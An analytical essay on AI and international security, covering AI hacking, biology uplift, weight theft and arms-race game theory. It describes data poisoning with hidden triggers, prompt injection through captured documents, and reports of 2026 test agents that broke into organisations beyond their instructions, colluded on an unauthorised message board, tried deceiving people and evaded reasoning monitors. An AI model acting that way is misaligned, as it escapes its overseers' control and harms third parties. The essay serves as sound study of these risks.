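Defenders can use the same skills, because they must find a flaw before they can fix it. In 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The seven finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at about $152 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. That is cheap, but an attacker may need only one of the 27 flaws left unfixed.

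Timing matters more than skill alone. Suppose an organisation takes 10 days to learn of a flaw and another 20 to test and install the fix, while attackers take 25 days to find the flaw and use it. The organisation is exposed for five days. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster, except that testing and installing the fix still takes 20 days. The organisation needs 21 days and the attackers need 2.5, so the exposure grows to 18.5 days. If the organisation also cuts testing and installation to two days, the exposure falls to half a day. The same reasoning supports the NCSC's advice to fix exposed systems within hours and to disconnect old systems that nobody can repair.

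Defenders also benefit if they get a new model first. OpenAI is giving Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then to a wider group of defenders. Their head start lasts until attackers can obtain an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, and it has since found a shorter lag. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the skill seen in Zero Energy.

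Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether the two can be told apart. With AI hacking, the advantage varies between organisations. A software company that installs fixes overnight may become safer while a hospital with 15-year-old equipment becomes less safe. Attack and defence mostly can't be told apart. A government that sees a rival train a model to find software flaws cannot know whether the rival intends to repair its own systems or break into others.

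### Help with biological weapons

An AI model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but it still needs a person to do the laboratory work for a biological attack. AISI finds that leading models now score far higher on its biology questions than human experts, who scored 38%. It adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that represent some of the skills needed to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI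 group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so the result is compatible with AI almost doubling the completion rate. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and companies have since surpassed the models it used several times. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

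Anthropic's findings are more worrying, but they concern well-resourced groups rather than novices. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the models, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A state laboratory or well-funded group already has trained staff and equipment, so good advice may help it more than it helps a beginner. Anthropic's finding is a developer's judgement of its own model, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do. Testing how much a 2026 model helps both novices and trained scientists would tell us more than either finding.

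### Stealing a model or tampering with it

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model where its developer can't monitor it and train it to stop refusing requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND study, identifies 38 ways attackers might steal weights. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates its development more strictly, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

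Theft of an AI model matters more when an army depends on it. An enemy with a copy gains some of the army's capability and can also study the model's weaknesses. For example, the enemy can show the copy thousands of disguised vehicles to learn which disguises fool it. The army would see none of these tests and might discover the weakness only in battle.

The risk of theft also changes the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, building costs 1 and a state that builds alone takes 2 from its rival. Suppose a state that does not build has a 60% chance of stealing its rival's weapon at no cost, and that a successful theft produces a standoff. Building alone then yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, and refraining alone yields 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8. Refraining is now better both when the rival refrains (0 rather than −0.2) and when it builds (−0.8 rather than −1). If the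 chance of theft is below one-half, building remains the dominant strategy. Better security therefore makes racing more attractive by protecting the leader's gains. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because companies also build AI to sell, and a thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled staff to develop the next one.

An attacker can poison a model's training data by adding material that teaches the model a hidden fault. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The fault in these experiments was harmless and made the model produce gibberish when it encountered a particular phrase. Nobody knows whether the number holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. A fault in a military model could stay hidden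 through peacetime tests if those tests never included the trigger, and then appear at once in every unit that used the model.

Attackers can manipulate a model without access to its training through prompt injection. They put commands in a web page, email or other document, and a model that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. Armies are especially exposed because intelligence work consists largely of reading what the enemy has written. For instance, commands planted in a captured file could lead a model to leave a headquarters out of its summary, and an officer who reads only the summary would not notice the omission. OpenAI says Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a determined enemy can keep trying.

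### Agents that exceed their instructions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been running the agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be seeking information on how the exercises were scored, not the answers themselves.

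Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, and one of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

AISI also had an incident that month, during an exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could work as a human attacker would. OpenAI says that AISI named the networks the agents could attack but did not tell them how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that some agents tried routes that involved deceiving real people, although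 AISI had never instructed them to do so.

All these agents were working on hacking exercises, which may make such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. This is only part of the explanation, because some of its agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The incidents led OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI to pause some of their work.

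It is unclear whether newer models are safer. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI's own simulations had the opposite result. Astra attacked forbidden targets through the software they relied on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the different tasks probably explain the different results. A model that behaves safely in one test may still misbehave in situations its developer did not think to test.

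Developers monitor what AI agents do and the reasoning they write down as they work. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to try. The company has seen little sign that Astra does this unprompted.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Investigators usually trace a cyberattack through the attackers' servers, tools and habits, then work out who the attackers work for. Shared AI tools make those clues less useful. The European Union's cyber defence team reportedly found that the hackers who attacked the European Commission had used ARTEX, a free AI hacking program, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and to North Korea use the same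 program, so finding it in a network does little to identify the attacker.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed that AI had enabled the attack on the benefits department. He did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because a victim could have correctly traced it to OpenAI's agents and still easily have wrongly concluded that someone at OpenAI had decided to attack. Even OpenAI, which had all the records, did not identify its agents as the likely source until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

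If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and the victim had been an American government department, the usual reading of international law would not hold China responsible unless it had instructed, directed or controlled the company's acts. The records that could settle the question would be in China, so the Chinese government could claim that an attack it had ordered was an accident. If the attack really was an accident, the government might be unable to prove it.

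Deterrence is also weaker here because a threat of retaliation only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, and nobody is making that decision. The threat can still give governments a reason to make their companies supervise AI agents more closely, but it cannot prevent every accident.

Accidents can also end cooperation between states that both want it. In the repeated game described earlier, each state holds back until the other attacks, then retaliates forever. Suppose that in each round each state has a 5% chance that its agents attack without orders, and that the victim cannot tell this from a deliberate attack. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% per round, so cooperation ends after about ten rounds on average. A state can avoid this by waiting for an explanation before it retaliates, but the delay also gives a dishonest rival time to invent one.

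## The view that rivals are bound to race

Many people in Washington and in the AI industry believe that no state can risk slowing down its AI development while a rival carries on, even though accidents, theft and misuse give states reasons to do so. They expect great rewards for whoever first develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and think the others may never catch up. On this view, a state that held back alone would give up the lead without preventing anyone else from building the technology.

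### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He predicts that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

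Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. In 100 hours of ground fighting, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

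He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Superintelligence would therefore take away the loser's second strike, which Jervis and Schelling saw as the main source of stability between nuclear powers.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could be permanent. Each side would be tempted to break out, breaching the agreement suddenly or in secret to gain a decisive lead, and would expect the other to be tempted too. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could have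 escaped retaliation by rushing to build more. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, the first state to build a few could dominate the rest, and he thinks a halt to AI development would be unstable in the same way.

Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of AI seriously and thinks a close race would be the worst way to face them. The United States could stop for six months to make its systems safer if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. He therefore wants the United States to get far ahead and, once it is clearly going to win, to offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

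This plan is weakest when the United States makes its offer. Chinese leaders who believed they were about to lose for good would have reason to attack American data centres while they still could, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for such attacks to be strong. They would also have to trust the United States to keep its promise, because if superintelligence is as powerful as he says, they would have no way to enforce it.

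### The argument in 2026

The same reasoning is now common in American policy debates. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect that American law would bind American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and conclude that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead.

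One of Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples supports a narrower claim than they make. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, but as they acknowledge, the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. The example gives good reason to doubt that governments will enforce a treaty, but little evidence about whether they could detect cheating.

In September 2026, President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins." He was rejecting a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Amodei accepts part of the racing argument. He thinks the United States can slow down only as much as it can without China catching up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*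 (2026).

Trump and Aschenbrenner both want the United States to win the race, but they disagree about the danger. Aschenbrenner thinks it could end in disaster but that the United States must run it anyway. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to want a treaty, even one that every country would keep.

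### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the argument to four numbers. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, less than one-half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

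Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). But accelerating also brings the cost c, which the country would have avoided by holding back too.

Now suppose that the rival accelerates. Accelerating in reply raises a country's chance of being first from x to 0.5, which is worth the same (0.5 − x)(A − B). The cost c no longer affects the choice, because the rival's decision has already imposed it on both countries. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. It is a dominant strategy if it is also the best reply to a rival that holds back, which requires

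(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 3.

| Payoff to one country | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
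| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

When c is 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating if its rival holds back and 1.6 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. When c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 4.6 instead of 6, so joint restraint is an equilibrium. A race in which each gets 3 is also an equilibrium.

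If c is zero, each country gets 6 whether both hold back or both race, so a race leaves neither worse off. This is roughly how Trump describes the situation. The racing argument describes a tragedy only if the danger is real but smaller than the gain from accelerating, which here means c is between 0 and 1.6.

Even in the stag hunt, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Holding back is the better choice if that probability is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by c. If c is 3, the probability must be above 1.6/3, or about 53%. If c is 16, it only has to be above 10%. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, as long as neither country is certain that the other will race.

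A government could also try to change the other values in this rule. If the country that comes second receives 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the game with c = 1 becomes a stag hunt. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same effect. That could happen if neglecting safety saved less time than developers expect.

Abraham and colleagues point out that their model uses the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer adds to the danger, the game can change again. For example, if c is 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, each country gets 3 in a race, but a country that holds back alone gets 3.4. This is the game of chicken, in which the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to hold back. Supporters of the racing view would have to show that losing the race is worse than the extra danger a second racer creates.

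### When the race lasts for years

Countries can change their plans many times before AGI arrives. In the repeated version of the model, each round has a probability *p* of ending without AGI, in which case another round follows. In each such round, both countries earn interim returns from less advanced AI. A country's interim return is *C* if both hold back and *F* if it accelerates alone.

Suppose at first that each country chooses one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if

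((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When *c* is 1, the part in square brackets is 0.6. If *p* is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives, and a country prefers to hold back if doing so yields at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating would. If *p* is 0.5, there is only one round on average, and the difference must be more than 0.6.

Interim returns can also destroy restraint that would otherwise be stable. When *c* is 3 and *p* is 0.9, a country that accelerates alone loses 1.4 when AGI arrives. But if it earns 0.2 more than a cautious country in each of the nine earlier rounds, the 1.8 it gains outweighs that loss. Commercial competition could therefore cause a race even between countries that fear AGI more than they want it. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these returns. A faster company may win customers by releasing each model first, or it may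 lose them through accidents.

Retaliation can sustain restraint here too. Suppose that both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose also that c is 1, *p* is 0.9 and there are no interim returns. The first country to accelerate has a 10% chance that AGI arrives before its rival responds, in which case its expected payoff is 6.6. Otherwise both race, and it gets 5. Its average payoff is 5.16, less than the 6 it could get by holding back, so restraint holds. But if the first country also earns an interim profit of 1 before its rival responds, its average rises to 6.06, and restraint fails.

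Retaliation works less well as AGI gets closer. Without interim profits, restraint in this example holds only if *p* is above 0.375. If *p* is 0.3, a country gains by accelerating first, averaging 6.12. The model keeps *p* fixed, but in reality *p* would probably fall as the technology improved. Restraint could then fail in the late rounds and, because countries would expect that, in earlier rounds too, as it does in a game with a known last round.

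### Tan's "suicide region"

In the RAND model, a large enough catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it no longer does so once a race has begun. By then, each player is deciding whether to deploy AGI now or let the other deploy it first, rather than how fast to work.

Let V be the value of AGI and I the cost of deploying it. With probability *p*, which from here on means the chance of success, the AI does what its developer intended. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. In the simplest case, the winner takes everything, so the two payoffs are:

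- for the player who deploys: *p*V − (1 − *p*)D − I
- for the player who comes second: −(1 − *p*)D

The expected damage, (1 − *p*)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them, leaving a difference of *p*V − I. Deploying is therefore better than coming second whenever V is above I/*p*, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that I is 10, *p* is 0.8 and D is 100. A player prefers deploying to coming second once V exceeds 10/0.8 = 12.5. But deploying produces an expected gain only once V exceeds (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5, because V must also cover the expected damage of 20. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. If V is 25, a player expects to lose 10 by deploying and 20 by letting the rival deploy, so it deploys. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, Tan compares the risk of extinction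 in such a race to a "cost of doing business".

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. There, *p* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. A state that doesn't attack avoids this damage and gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if *p*V − (1 − *p*)D − I is above 0, so the prize must be worth more than (I + (1 − *p*)D)/*p*, a threshold that rises with D.

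| Damage to each side if things go wrong (D) | Value at which a nuclear first strike pays | Value at which deploying AGI beats coming second | Value at which deploying AGI breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

A tenfold increase in the damage makes a nuclear attack much less attractive. The same increase doesn't change the value at which a player would deploy AGI to avoid coming second, so the suicide region grows from a width of 25 to 250. The difference arises entirely because a state that refrains from a nuclear strike prevents the war it would have started, whereas a player that refrains from deploying AGI faces the same risk from its rival's system.

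The probability of a catastrophe still matters, because a developer whose AI fails doesn't collect the prize. If *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which deploying beats coming second doubles to 25. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. This follows if developers learn from the disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they also learn that their own systems are less reliable than they thought, they should become more cautious.

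A player who believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the damage by 0.1 × 100 = 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium and sees it in how Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to be first. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

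### Making the winner pay or share

Because the damage cancels out only when both sides bear it equally, Tan looks for a cost that falls on the winner alone. A planner who cared about both players would count the damage twice, and in the example would deploy AGI only if it were worth more than (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan shows that the player who deploys would use the same threshold if it had to pay an extra 2D, or 200, whenever its AI failed.

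Nobody could collect that payment after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that a developer put up money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equations, the developer pays the liability only if the AI fails, so with a 20% chance of failure, a certain loss of 40 would have the same effect as a possible loss of 200. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold and could cover accidents that people survive.

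Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also recommend liability in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arguing that companies can profit from AI they haven't properly checked while society bears much of the risk. Some liability already exists. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, told companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But an American law would directly change the payoffs only of companies that American courts can reach, and there is no authority above the American and Chinese governments to hold deposits from both. If the law made those companies wait and had no effect on Chinese companies, the Chinese companies could deploy first.

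Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the player who comes second receives a fraction s of the value, deploying is better than coming second only when V exceeds I/((1 − 2s)*p*). With s at 0.4, this threshold rises from 12.5 to 62.5, which matches the planner's. With an equal split, neither player has any reason to be first. The share needed to match the planner's threshold grows with the danger, from 40% when D is 100 to about 49% when D is 1,000.

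A promise to share has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, because the loser can't force a completely dominant winner to hand over a 40% share. If the loser keeps enough power to enforce the promise, the winner hasn't taken everything, and the pressure to race was weaker to begin with. Sharing is more believable if it starts before anyone has won, for example through joint ownership of the computers that would run AGI.

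Tan also expects inspections to have mixed effects. A country has time to be careful if it sees that its rival is years from AGI, but it may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it sees that the rival is about to finish. He therefore wants countries to combine inspections with a shared prize.

### Does the winner take everything?

Both models depend heavily on the difference between first and second place. In the RAND example, if B rises from 2 to 9, the gain from accelerating falls to 0.2, and even a modest danger makes restraint an equilibrium. If B is 12, so that learning from someone else's work is an advantage, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does.

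Recent experience suggests that coming second still brings considerable benefits. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leaders by less than a year, which implies that the first developer to reach a capability is not the only one to have it for long. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had reportedly trained for less than $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly used the outputs of Western models to train it, and note that large technology companies adopted it within days or weeks. This is a threat to American companies, as they say, but it also shows how quickly a follower can benefit from the leader's work.

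Aschenbrenner could reply that all this happened before AI could rapidly improve itself, and that a lag of a few months would matter far more afterwards. Evidence about today's models can't rule this out. But for his argument to hold, the leader must also build the sensors, drones and interceptors that the model designs, in large enough numbers to disable an entire nuclear force before the other side reacts. If even a few missile submarines survived, the loser could still threaten terrible retaliation. Experts disagree about whether this threat would remain. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. In the second case, A and B would be close together and c would be large, which favours restraint.

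### A leader and a laggard

The models also treat the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead in advanced AI models and chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds this gap to a model in which two states either race to superintelligence or pause. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

The RAND numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first if both countries go at the same pace. By accelerating alone, it could raise its chance to 90%, while China could raise its own from 20% to 40%. If A − B is 8, the American gain is 0.8 and the Chinese gain is 1.6. If c is 1, the United States would rather hold back as long as China does, but China does better by accelerating whatever the United States does. The United States then accelerates too, and both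 end up 1 worse off than if both had held back.

If restrictions on chip exports meant that accelerating alone raised China's chance only to 30%, its gain would fall to 0.8, less than the loss of 1, and joint restraint would become an equilibrium. Dodge and Hochberg want such restrictions so that the United States can win the race. In this example, the restrictions also remove China's reason to cheat, if Chinese leaders believe in the danger.

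A leader that is confident of winning may not want joint restraint. If a race raised the American chance of being first from 80% to 98%, the United States would get 8.84 by racing and 8.4 under joint restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) acknowledges this possibility and replies that a catastrophe would hurt the winner too, and that nobody can be sure of winning in advance. The first reply depends on the size of the catastrophe, since the United States would prefer restraint in this example only if c were above 1.44.

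Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries judge the danger the same way. If one government puts c at zero, it accelerates whatever its rival does, and the other's best reply is to accelerate too, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race. They also assume that governments decide how fast companies work. In September, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, but Trump rejected it.

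### A race already under way

The two models lead to different conclusions about catastrophe because they have different starting points. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues allow both countries to hold back. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race has already begun. Once the rival has accelerated, c no longer affects the decision in the RAND model, so it leads to the same conclusion as Tan's.

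Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which both players wait. Suppose V is 25 and D is 100, as before, and each player gets 0 if neither deploys. A player that deploys alone expects −10, and one that waits while its rival deploys expects −20. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and expects −15. This is a stag hunt, in which both waiting and both deploying are equilibria.

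In this game, a player should wait if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to wait. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls below 3%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a player that is unsure of its rival, and is irrelevant only to one that is certain the rival will deploy. But waiting is stable only while AGI is worth less than the break-even value, which is 37.5 in the first case. Above that value, a player gains by deploying even if its rival waits, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

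## The view that mutual restraint can be stable

The case for racing depends on superintelligence being powerful enough for one state to dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise but argue that it makes racing a mistake. They also accept that governments are well informed and care most about their own survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race is so dangerous even for its likely winner that each state would rather hold back, as long as its rival does too.

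### Why a decisive weapon is dangerous to build

A superintelligence that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces would threaten that enemy even before it was finished. China or Russia might attack American data centres or chip factories and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid such an attack, each with a flaw. Its rivals might not realise what was coming, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres needed would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. The United States also gains little by racing if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

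The other main danger is loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what the AI does. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a state could gain a decisive lead only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals would have time to match or sabotage a slower project. Such speed would also leave developers little time to check that their methods of control still worked. Even if those methods did work, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States instead of protecting it.

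In the RAND model, the prize for winning (A − B) and the shared danger (c) are separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that they rise together. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the danger rises enough to make joint restraint stable. If A − B doubles from 8 to 16 in the earlier example, the gain from accelerating doubles to 3.2, and c must be larger than that.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. Their printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 swapped, since it makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect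 and still be enough, but the low threshold depends on the payoffs they chose.

### From one game to the other

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and changes one payoff at a time.

| Payoff to one country | Supporters' view | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation has benefits |
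|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race (P) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proponents of this view assign a lower payoff to a joint race because AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways. Technical research might keep an AI system under control, but it would not stop a frightened rival from starting a war or a small group from using the system to seize power. They also assign a lower payoff to racing alone, because a narrow lead may not make a country dominant, especially if rivals can steal or sabotage its work. They assign a higher payoff to joint restraint because countries that cooperate can develop safety methods together and reduce the risk of war.

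Only the last change produces a stag hunt. Before that change, a country gets 3 whether it races alone or both countries show restraint, and it does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never worse for it than restraint. The conclusion seems to depend on benefits of cooperation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list but do not measure.

However, their case is stronger than it appears in their tables, because they subtract the added danger only when both countries race. A country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. Subtracting 1 for this would lower T from 3 to 2 in the third column, and joint restraint would then be an equilibrium without any extra benefits.

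### How likely must a catastrophe be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives a threshold for the change from one game to the other. Let W be the gain from winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control, and suppose the loser loses the same amount. Let q be the probability that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, which costs each side D. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are:

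- both pause (R): 0
- one races alone (T): (1 − q)W − qD
- both race (P): −qD
- one pauses alone (S): −(1 − q)W − qD

In a joint race, the chances of winning and losing W balance out, leaving only the expected damage. A state that expects its rival to pause gains by racing if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which is the same as

q < W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. If W is 10 and D is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%.

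| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses alone (S) | −14 | −26 |
| Order | T > R > P > S | R > T > P > S |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The loss from being beaten doesn't affect the threshold, because a state choosing between a joint pause and racing alone is not beaten in either case. It does affect how much a state must trust its rival. With these payoffs, pausing is better if the chance that the rival will pause is above (1 − q)W/(qD). This minimum is 44% when q is 20% and 81% when q is 12%. An agreement is therefore possible but fragile when q is just above the threshold.

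The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis say it is above zero. It concludes from these estimates that cooperation with China should be possible. This follows only if the company leaders also think a catastrophe would be many times worse than victory would be good. If the two are equal (D = W), the threshold is 50%. One reader replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing might value winning very highly. Company leaders also don't decide what governments do. The essay mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control", but says it is hard to know what to make of this.

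### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

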